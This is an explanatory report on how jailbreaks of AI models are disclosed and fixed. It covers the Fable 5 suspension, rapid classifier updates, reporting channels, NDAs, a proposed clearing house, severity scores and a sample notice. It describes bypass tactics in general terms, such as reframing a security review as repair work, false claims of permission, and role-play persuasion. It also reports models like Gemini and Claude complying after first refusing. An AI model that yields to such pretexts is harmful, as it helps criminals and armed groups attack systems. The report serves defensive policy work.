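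The value of secrecy depends on how many other jailbreaks are available for the same model. In May 2026, testers found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Withholding Barton-Cooper's template from people who wanted to attack that model protected very little, because they already had something that worked. Announcing that another jailbreak exists also carries little risk when a model already has hundreds of known ones. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers on the strongest models is much rarer, so keeping it secret protects more, and a hint about it would help attackers more because they have fewer alternatives. Whoever finds one has good reason to keep even its category private until the vendor has a fix.

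## Who acted on jailbreak announcements?

In June 2026 the US government issued an order in response to a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which led Anthropic to take the model offline the same day. The order didn't describe the jailbreak method. This is the clearest case so far of people acting on the bare news that a jailbreak exists. The people who visibly acted were officials, customers and security experts. The evidence on attackers comes mostly from other cases, and very little of it involves announcements.

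### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, in order to miss fewer harmful ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

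By June 11, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past the safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The same day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

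At 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". An Anthropic source told Axios that the officials gave no further details. The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specifics either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), whose script sent Fable a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

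The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### Was the jailbreak serious, and did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

Anthropic considered the finding minor. It gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as repair work. They then turned its answers into test scripts by hand.

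Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The administration complained that Anthropic wouldn't act. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, who said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or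 pause access.

Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic probably did decline to pull the model, since officials said they had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade it to, although Anthropic's own source described the afternoon's warning as the first. But nobody could have retrained a classifier in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the model was the only way to comply in time. Even a small security classifier takes most of a day to update, and Anthropic's fix took more than two weeks.

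Anthropic has better evidence on how serious the jailbreak was, since weaker models that anyone could use gave the same results. But the tests used known and planted flaws, which are probably easier to find than new ones, so they don't show how much further the technique could have taken someone with a harder target. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

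The directive also had reasons other than the jailbreak claim. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor also reported that officials were suspicious of a group linked to China, but accounts of its report differ. According to Fortune (2026), officials suspected that the group had already used the jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware says they suspected it had gained access to Mythos.

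Only prior use of the jailbreak would have weakened the case for keeping it secret. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when it discussed the jailbreak with the company.

### What people could do with and without the report

Anthropic had the full report, so it could repeat Amazon's prompts on other models and train a new classifier on the behaviour. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic could also measure the result, which was a block rate of over 99% but more false alarms.

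Moussouris had predicted something like this. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because defenders need a model to repair code and test the repair. She was too pessimistic about the fix, since the classifier did stop the technique, but it also hinders programmers with harmless requests. In July she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

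People who had only the directive could do far less. Customers could switch to another model, but they couldn't judge whether they needed to. Other AI companies couldn't tell from the directive whether their own models had the same weakness. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the other signatories hadn't read the Amazon report. They turned out to have a good case, but they were relying on her judgement and Anthropic's, much as the public was relying on the government's.

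Anthropic's statement on June 12 supplied some of the missing detail by describing the technique in general terms, and Moussouris added more within days. Attackers had little to gain from this, because Fable was offline and other models would do the same work without a jailbreak. For most jailbreaks, such disclosure would have been reckless, since the category is often all an attacker needs. A company that hosts its own model can end exposure to a jailbreak within hours by switching the model off, and can then discuss the method much more freely. But the suspension left every legitimate user without Fable for more than 18 days.

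The directive may well have sped up the fix. Anthropic regarded the behaviour as a borderline case involving routine defensive work, so without pressure it might not have changed the classifier. In the race model that would count as a large speed-up, s, even though by Anthropic's account the fix prevented very little harm. Pressure from people who can't see the details may lead a company's staff to work on the jailbreak in the news before a worse one.

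### Why a category name isn't enough to train a classifier

A developer can make some use of a description alone. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that an AI model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to a paper that Willison quotes, this lets the company adapt quickly by changing the rules. That should work well for a new forbidden subject. But a jailbreak usually disguises a subject that the rules already cover, so the developer needs to know what the disguise looks like.

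The name is nearly enough for a developer to imitate a simple disguise such as verse. For a combination of techniques, the developer would have to guess which techniques were used and how the prompt was worded, then test the guesses. A real example removes that guesswork and lets the developer check that the finished classifier blocks the actual attack, not just the developer's imitations of it.

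Classifiers that aren't updated with new examples do badly against new disguises. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used safety classifier, on 100 plainly harmful prompts and 300 disguised versions of them. The classifier blocked 72% of the plain prompts but a substantially smaller share of the disguised ones.

### Blocking a family of jailbreaks from a few samples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers learn to react quickly to new jailbreaks instead of trying to build a perfect defence. They tested this on six jailbreak methods and three models, including GPT-4o, each with a classifier that checked the user's prompts. The defenders saw one successful example of each method. Another AI model summarised how the example worked, then made 1,000 attempts per method to write imitations that asked for other harmful things. The defenders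 trained the classifier on these imitations and harmless conversations.

This cut the success rate of the same six methods to 0.4% of its original level. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions that the defenders hadn't seen, as an attacker might use after a fix, and the success rate of those fell to 6.4% of its original level. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

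Most of the improvement came from the imitations, which a machine could generate from a single example. When the defenders trained on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average. Training with all the imitations reduced that to about 1.3%.

Peng and colleagues said this approach suits misuse that does its damage gradually, but is inadequate if a single answer could cause a disaster. Their experiment also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is easier in a test with a ready-made judge than across millions of real conversations.

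*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor uses a similar process on live traffic to update the classifier it sells to businesses. Staff write a description of a new jailbreak technique and collect at least 30 examples. AI models then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless conversations in the same style, check them, and keep mainly those that the current classifier gets wrong.

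| Step | Approximate time |
| --- | --- |
| Staff confirm the threat and collect examples | 2 hours |
| AI models write new training conversations | 5 hours |
| AI models check and select them | 3 hours |
| The company retrains the classifier | 6 hours |
| Extra training, if the first result isn't good enough | 8 hours |

The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. From April to June 2026 it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, which included jailbreak techniques and new kinds of harmful content. The exception was an attack in a language that the AI models writing the training data didn't know well. These are the company's results for its own product. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so a jailbreak that builds up over a long conversation could still get through.

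Sangfor's experience with role-play jailbreaks shows the limits of disclosing only the name of an attack category. Before the update, its classifier caught 97% of the harmful role-play conversations in the test but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. Telling the company that attackers were using role-play would not have helped, since the classifier already treated role-play as suspicious. The company needed examples of both harmful and harmless role-play, and after training on them, the classifier caught 98% of the harmful conversations and flagged under 2% of the harmless ones.

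Neither Peng and colleagues nor Ming and colleagues tested a developer who had only an attack's name, so nobody has directly measured the advantage of having examples. The two studies also needed very different numbers of examples. Sangfor may have needed 30 because its standard is stricter. The company releases an update only if the classifier misses few attacks and raises few false alarms in realistic traffic.

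A developer can also produce examples of jailbreaks without waiting for a report. In *DARWIN* (2026), a classifier trains continuously on new jailbreaks that an AI system devises. The classifier caught 95% of unsafe content on average across nine tests. This approach makes the developer less dependent on outsiders, but a report is most valuable when it describes an attack that the developer's own search has missed.

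Stored examples can remain useful after attackers reword them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares each new prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. Its developers had an AI model swap words for synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts until each no longer resembled anything in the store. Only 1.4% of the reworded prompts succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the originals, perhaps because the rewording also removed what had made them work. A determined attacker would do better, since the model stopped rewording each prompt once it looked unfamiliar instead of continuing until a version succeeded.

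Quick updates strengthen the case for reporting privately. Suppose attackers search at the faster rate used earlier (λ = 0.2 a week) and a developer with examples finishes its fix in 24 hours. Attackers then have about a 3% chance of finding the method first. If the finder also publishes a good hint on the first day (h = 10), that chance rises to about 25%. Publishing the hint can't speed up the fix much, since it already takes only a day.

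However, the 24 hours start when the developer has the examples, and a public claim without details doesn't provide any. Sangfor's staff collect some of their examples from research papers and security forums, so published details help companies that no one who finds a jailbreak would think to contact.

### How criminals and armed groups get jailbreaks

Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* says Google found in January 2025 that state-sponsored groups from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had mostly failed to jailbreak its Gemini models. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were using new AI-enabled malware in real operations. By May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use.

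Many attackers got models to help them by telling simple lies. Google describes an attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini declined, but it helped after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. The attacker apparently learned from this and used the same excuse for several weeks.

Cisco's Talos security group found much the same in chat logs that hackers accidentally exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers often overcame a refusal just by claiming they had permission to do the work. Nick Biasini of Cisco had hoped for more protection, but noted that people who look for flaws professionally also need to use the models.

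HEAL Security, citing a Bloomberg report, describes a hacker who attacked Mexican government systems between December 2025 and early January 2026. The hacker prompted Claude in Spanish to play a role. Claude refused at first but complied after repeated persuasion. When Claude reached its limits, the hacker switched to ChatGPT.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that other criminals buy jailbroken models and AI hacking services on underground markets. For example, Google reported in February 2026 that a service called Xanthorox presented itself as an independent AI model but ran on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers don't have to know any jailbreak, or even that the service relies on one.

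ThreatCluster's *Russian Hacker Develops AI-Powered Pentesting Tool from Jailbroken Models* (2026) says that a hacker known as Trim posted detailed jailbreak techniques for free on a Russian-language forum on March 31, 2026, and later launched a commercial tool that used jailbroken Claude Opus models to look for weaknesses in websites. Trim had reportedly bought access to Claude Opus on the grey market for $4. In a separate case, Security Boulevard (2026) reported that a lone Russian speaker used a jailbroken Gemini model to expand a fraud operation aimed at followers of the MAGA and QAnon movements.

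Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, learned to jailbreak chatbots through in-person training. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said foreign trainers, some linked to Islamic State, had taught selected commanders to use and jailbreak chatbots. Former members of one faction described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for about 30 to 50 people. The Decoder quotes a description of trainers using a projector to show the method.

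Members could still ask the trainers for help if a chatbot refused a request, and if a company blocked an account, they moved to another. Both main factions set up dedicated AI teams of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and passed their questions up to these teams. Former members said AI had helped the group make more powerful explosives and plan attacks with smaller units. The study doesn't measure how much difference this made or test whether the same jailbreaks would work on the latest models.

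None of these accounts traces an attack to a prompt that a safety researcher had published. Such an attack may still have happened, because Juelich's interviews show how jailbreaks reached Boko Haram's commanders but not where the trainers first got them. If even one member of a network like this follows jailbreak news, a public hint could reach others who would never have read it themselves.

Still, the cases suggest that an announcement would have done little to help these attackers with ordinary hacking. Someone who can get a model's help by claiming to have permission has no reason to wait for news of a universal jailbreak. The hint multiplier should therefore be close to 1 for requests that models handle leniently, and higher for requests guarded by only the strongest classifiers.

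### Did any announcement start a search?

The best evidence comes from criminal forums during the Fable episode. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), published by the security company ZeroFox on June 16, describes a post in which Profession, a user of the forum Exploit, asked whether anyone had already tested "the jailbreak". Profession could have been reacting to the news from Washington, but ZeroFox doesn't say when Profession wrote it or which jailbreak the post referred to. The question also doesn't show that Profession had found a method.

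Another post shows that at least one attacker didn't need an announcement; Fable's release seems to have been enough. On June 10, two days before the directive, a Russian speaker called d4rm3an claimed on the forum ReHub to have got past Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. d4rm3an shared a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. ZeroFox didn't confirm that the jailbreak worked, and getting past the system prompt wouldn't necessarily defeat the separate classifiers.

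ZeroFox found no offers of Fable or Mythos jailbreaks on the messaging service Telegram, but that is weak evidence that the news had no effect. Anyone prompted by the directive to look for a jailbreak had less than five hours before Fable went offline. By the time the model returned, the technique was public and Anthropic had a classifier to block it. The episode is therefore a poor test of how attackers respond to a claim made without details, although it is a good test of how governments and customers respond.

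There is even less evidence about Pliny's July claim to have a jailbreak for every flagship model. Criminals had already heard similar claims. On June 8 a Telegram user advertised jailbreaks for nearly all the major models, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The seller may have been lying, but anyone who believed the advertisement would have learned little from Pliny's post six weeks later, except that a well-known jailbreaker was making a similar claim.

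Criminals respond to detailed disclosures of software flaws. In the logs that Cisco studied, a French-speaking hacker with modest programming skills used AI to turn public information about React2Shell, a critical flaw, into an automated tool. The hacker scanned 9,180 machines and stole passwords and source code from 54 systems. Axios doesn't describe a comparable case involving a jailbreak that its finder had announced but not released.

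All this evidence has gaps, and they depend on how each case came to light.

| Case | Source of the jailbreak | How outsiders found out | Who would escape notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini user with a competition excuse | Trial and error | Google observed use of its own model | Users of downloaded models |
| Hackers in Cisco's logs | Improvised excuses | The hackers left their logs exposed | Careful hackers |
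| Attack on Mexican government systems | Own prompts and persistence | Researchers analysed the conversation logs | Attackers whose logs nobody recovers |
| Xanthorox customers | Bought as a service | Google investigated the service | Buyers in private sales |
| Trim and d4rm3an | Posted on forums | Researchers read the forums | People who share only in closed groups |
| Boko Haram | Taught in person | Former members gave interviews | Groups whose members nobody can interview |

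Developers' reports have the most obvious bias, because a developer can describe only the misuse it detects. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude in seven areas, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Attackers whose jailbreaks evade Anthropic's monitoring wouldn't appear in such a report, though they are the most likely to have a new method. Microsoft also sees only part of the misuse. OpenClaw AI, a secondary source, says Microsoft reported in March 2026 that two North Korean groups were using jailbroken models to write malware and create fake identities.

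The Cisco logs and the Boko Haram interviews are valuable because they don't depend on developers detecting misuse, but they have other biases. Hackers who leave their logs exposed are probably less skilled than average and may rely more on crude excuses. Former members of an armed group may exaggerate or misremember, and they can describe only the period before they left.

Even perfect detection of misuse would miss much of an announcement's effect, because chat logs record what someone typed but not what they had read beforehand. The number of cases is also small. If announcements had played a part in a third of all attacks that used jailbreaks, and investigators always noticed, seven randomly chosen cases would still include none that involved an announcement about 6% of the time, and these seven are far from random.

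Developers that run their own models could get much better evidence by counting jailbreak attempts in the weeks before and after an announcement and checking whether the new attempts resemble the announced category. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, so it could make this comparison if it started soon after an announcement. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

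## How can an announcement be made useful without revealing the method?

Vendors need the attack method, users need to know what to do, and officials need a severity assessment they can trust. One public post can't meet all these needs without also giving attackers the method. The finder has to send different information to different people at different times, and get someone credible to vouch for whatever stays private. In late 2026 the hardest part is often getting the method to every vendor that needs it.

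### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the main developers' reporting channels in August 2026. "NDA" below means "non-disclosure agreement", and HackerOne is a website that runs reporting programmes for companies.

| Developer and subject | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme, by application | NDA |
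| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Fable 5 | Unpaid HackerOne programme, open to anyone | No NDA; finders agree the timing of publication with Anthropic and may warn other vendors |
| OpenAI, the same types of weapon | Bounty programme, by application | NDA |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |
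| Meta | Nothing specific to jailbreaks | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

Smaller companies are no more open to reports of AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the study of 264 AI vendors, found that only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers). Vendors seem most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary security flaws.

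Google excludes jailbreaks because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work. That may be a fair reason not to pay a bounty for each prompt, but it doesn't justify making the details hard to send, since Sangfor updated its classifier in about a day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives. They could label an answer unsafe with the thumbs-down button, but nobody acknowledged the complaint. On the legal form, Google asked why the answer broke the law in the user's country and warned that it might take no action. Neither option had a place to explain a method that works on hundreds of questions.

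Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the large differences between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the Fable 5 suspension. Another possible explanation is that secrecy is more valuable for biological weapons than for most hacking, since in the race model it is worth most when a single use of the method could be catastrophic. But that would justify keeping the prompt only from the public, not from OpenAI.

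In 2024 Anthropic also invited anyone to report model safety problems by email, outside the bounty programmes, with enough detail to reproduce them. An email address helps, but the sender may never learn whether a person read the message, as Barton-Cooper found with xAI. Finders also take a legal risk, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's usage policy, and the protections companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

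### How an NDA can stop a warning

Suppose a finder has a prompt that gets both Claude and ChatGPT to give detailed help with a biological weapon. The finder joins Anthropic's bounty programme, signs the NDA and submits the prompt. The finder then needs Anthropic's express consent to disclose the jailbreak outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The agreement has no clear exception for warning another affected company, such as OpenAI, so a cautious finder would have to ask Anthropic's permission and wait.

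Reporting to OpenAI first doesn't help, because its NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A finder who signs with one company may break that agreement by submitting the same prompt to the other. This becomes a bigger problem the more widely a jailbreak works, because more companies need to hear about it.

NDAs reduce the risk that a finder will publish a dangerous prompt before there is a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and propose that the agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers. Under their proposal, finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. This seems right, because warning a competitor's safety team carries far less risk than posting on social media.

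Even a bare announcement can break a vendor's rules. In its bug bounty terms on HackerOne, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. A post like Pliny's would have broken those terms without that permission.

Anthropic gives itself more freedom when it finds the flaw. If a software maintainer doesn't respond to its report within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator. When a flaw affects many projects, it aims to notify all of them before going public. Someone who finds a jailbreak could reasonably ask for the same terms.

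### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main long-term proposal is an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. A finder would submit a jailbreak once. The clearing house would check the finder's identity, have specialists judge the quality of the harmful answers, and grade the jailbreak on a scale that all the developers had helped write. It would then send the details to every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty jointly funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

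A clearing house would solve several of the problems with bare announcements. It could vouch for secret findings, as Kaminsky's proposed council would have done, and save each finder from working out which companies to contact and how.

Parts of a system for reporting AI flaws to developers already exist. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. It is at an early stage and works only if developers respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement between members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This could solve part of the NDA problem, because Anthropic can pass on a jailbreak even if an NDA prevents its finder from doing so. But the agreement doesn't cover developers outside the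 Forum, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use it.

CERT/CC has also handled jailbreaks, including Inception in 2025. A complaint in December 2026 suggests that coordination may not have produced a lasting fix. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a story on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, a researcher who had worked with CERT/CC staff reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch in November, the researcher tried Inception again and found the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher also said Anthropic didn't answer further reports.

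iGuRu.gr takes the complaint from IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, so its story isn't independent confirmation. The 2025 notice from CERT/CC lists Claude among the services that Inception affected, but it can't confirm that the prompts still worked in November 2026 or that Anthropic ignored anyone. "Resolved" could also have been true when Anthropic wrote it, because a fix for one model may not carry over to the next. A clearing house could catch that by keeping every prompt and trying it again on each new release.

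### More recipients, more leaks

One objection to a clearing house is that it would tell more people the method. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 7% with seven recipients, 39% with 50 and 78% with 150.

The DNS case suggests that 1% may overestimate the chance that a careful vendor leaks. At that rate, roughly 150 vendors would have had only a 22% chance of keeping the secret until the patch, as they did. A jailbreak could also have far fewer recipients. Barton-Cooper's main test covered models from seven developers, and telling seven developers would carry about a 7% risk of a leak at the 1% rate. If attackers search at the faster rate used earlier (λ = 0.2 a week), they have about an 18% chance of finding the method in any given week, so the 7% risk is worth taking if it gets the other developers protected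 even a week sooner.

This calculation assumes that recipients leak by accident, but some may have a legal duty to pass on what they learn. Microsoft faced this problem with its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that their products can detect attacks from the first day.

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped sending proof-of-concept code to partners in countries where companies must report flaws to the government. Those partners would instead get a general written description, at the same time as the patch. The month before, attackers had broken into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft dated the earliest attempts to July 7, the day before its first patches, and attributed the early attacks to groups based in China, where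 companies must report flaws to the government within 48 hours. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative suspected a leak. He told The Register that Microsoft's partners had received details on June 24, July 3 and July 7.

Nobody has publicly proved that a partner leaked the flaws, and there is at least one other explanation. A researcher had used them to win a prize at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, and the organisers had announced the product and the two types of flaw involved. That gave attackers a fairly good hint and about seven weeks to work from it. If they found the method that way, Microsoft restricted its partners over something the contest's partial disclosure had caused.

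A jailbreak clearing house would have the same problem with Chinese developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the models most vulnerable to Barton-Cooper's template, so its developer needed the details more than most. It isn't clear whether China's reporting rule covers jailbreaks, but a clearing house would have to plan for the possibility that it does. If a model is open-weight, the clearing house can download it, run the withheld prompts on its own computers and send the developer only the results. The developer would learn that its model fails, and could ask for a retest after retraining it. It would still have to find out why the model fails, so a fix would take longer than if it had the prompts.

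### Would companies want to know?

Companies may also prefer not to receive reports, because people harmed by a jailbreak could use a written warning that the company ignored to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this is one reason developers leave reports unanswered. They cite legal scholars' warnings and OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism.

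This shows that at least one developer cared about liability, but not that any developer ignored a jailbreak report because of it. The emails could also have gone unanswered because the safety team was overworked. A clearing house would make deliberate ignorance harder because it would keep a dated record of every warning it sent. That might lead a company worried about liability to fix flaws faster or to refuse to take part. Governments could change the incentive by giving some legal protection to companies that act promptly on reports and none to those that refuse to accept them.

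Silence has its own costs for companies. A finder who gets no answer may publish the prompt to force a fix, or sell it.

### Public results and private evidence

Some organisations already split their findings between the public and a restricted group. MLCommons, a consortium that produces standard tests for AI, published its first full jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and disguised with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for the plain requests to 18.7% for the disguised ones.

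| Information | Who can see it |
| --- | --- |
| Each model's overall grade and how much worse it did under attack | Everyone |
| Results for each type of harm and each type of attack, averaged over all eight models | Everyone |
| How one model did on one type of harm or attack | Authorised reviewers |
| Which attacks MLCommons used, the prompts and the code | Authorised reviewers |

Averaging over all the models hides which model is weakest against which attack. A reader learns that role-play worked well overall, but not which model to try it on. This probably hinders attackers little, because the models are free to download and the jailbreaks come from published work. Keeping the prompts secret does more to protect the benchmark, since a developer that had them could train its model to pass the test without making it safer.

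Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. For weapons that can cause mass casualties, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the average over all models. They were equally cautious about child sexual exploitation at first, but child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to release those results once it can attach margins of error, which it can't do yet, partly because it has only 24 requests for each type of harm. If a model gave unsafe answers to 11% of 24 independent requests, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

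The weak point is outside checking. MLCommons reserves the full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers, but Maple and colleagues mention only one review of the attacks so far, by one of MLCommons' own member organisations. Readers who doubt the results have to trust MLCommons to choose good reviewers.

0DIN, a bug bounty programme that Mozilla launched in 2024, buys jailbreaks from their finders, publishes summaries and sells the prompts to subscribers. Payment gives finders a reason to report jailbreaks instead of posting them on social media, and subscriptions give small companies examples for their classifiers. But each new subscriber adds a risk of leaks, and criminals can subscribe too, so 0DIN has to know who its customers are. A business that sells secrets also benefits when its public summaries sound alarming, but subscribers can test the prompts, so 0DIN couldn't get away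 for long with the kind of invented flaw that Kaminsky feared.

### Scoring a secret jailbreak

A severity score could tell officials and customers how worried to be without telling them how the attack works. Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the Fable 5 suspension. As Anthropic explains, the scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

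- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when nobody else could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can find the flaw. The Amazon report on Fable 5 would probably have scored low for the same reason. A published score might have calmed the reaction in June, but only if someone other than Anthropic had calculated it.

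The discoverability score causes problems for partial disclosure because a confidential jailbreak gets a zero, which can lower its overall level. If developers fix high-scoring jailbreaks first, a finder who keeps quiet may wait longer for a fix than one who posts the prompt. Scorers can correct for this because Anthropic lets them raise the final level, though not lower it. A simpler rule would be to set the deadline for the fix using only the other three scores, and use discoverability to decide whether the developer needs to switch something off in the meantime.

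An announcement should also give only the overall level. Attackers would learn from a high discoverability score that a short search was likely to succeed, and from a high score for ease of weaponisation that they would need little skill to turn the technique into an attack.

### A sample notice

Suppose that many people use AI shopping assistants, which buy things on their behalf. A finder discovers that several of these assistants skip the check on their user's approval when a product page has an impossible delivery date, such as February 30. A dishonest seller could use this to sell people things they never asked for. (The weakness is invented.) The finder reports it to a clearing house, which sends the details to four affected developers on December 28. They expect to need until January 25 to fix it. On January 4 the clearing house publishes this notice:

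| Line of the notice | What it tells an attacker |
| --- | --- |
| "Until January 25, set your shopping assistant to ask you before every purchase." | An attack can make assistants buy things without permission. The line gives the result but not the cause. |
| "The problem affects assistants from at least four developers." | The cause is probably something the products share, so a method that works on one is worth trying on others. |
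| "Two outside laboratories, named below, reproduced it on January 2." | The attack is real, and a search for it can succeed. |
| "We are withholding how it works. The four developers have had full details since December 28." | Fixes are on the way, so there is a limited time to find the method. |
| "On January 25 we will publish the type of weakness and advice for developers. The test prompts will stay private." | Anyone who already has the method should use it before that date. |

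The wording of the first line matters most. The clearing house could have told users to avoid products with impossible delivery dates. That advice would stop the attack and be much less of a nuisance than approving every purchase, but it would also reveal the method. Asking for approval every time is a general precaution, like Kaminsky's DNS patch, so it doesn't point to any one attack.

The race model gives a rough estimate of how much this difference matters. Suppose attackers search at λ = 0.2 a week, the fix is three weeks away and the notice can't speed it up. Without a notice, attackers would have the method for about 5.2 days on average before the fix. If the notice makes them 1.5 times as fast (h = 1.5), this rises to 7.2 days, and users' precautions have to prevent about 27% of the harm for the notice to be worthwhile. That seems possible if changing the setting takes ten seconds.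 If the notice mentions delivery dates and h is 10, the average rises to 17.5 days and the precautions have to prevent about 70% of the harm, but few public warnings get enough people to act for that.

The second line leaves out the developers' names, so users can't tell whether their assistant is affected. That is acceptable here because the precaution is easy and everyone can take it. If the only precaution were to stop using the product, the notice would have to name the affected products, or many people would give up safe ones unnecessarily. The notice should also include an address for developers who haven't heard from the clearing house, since "at least four" means more may be affected.

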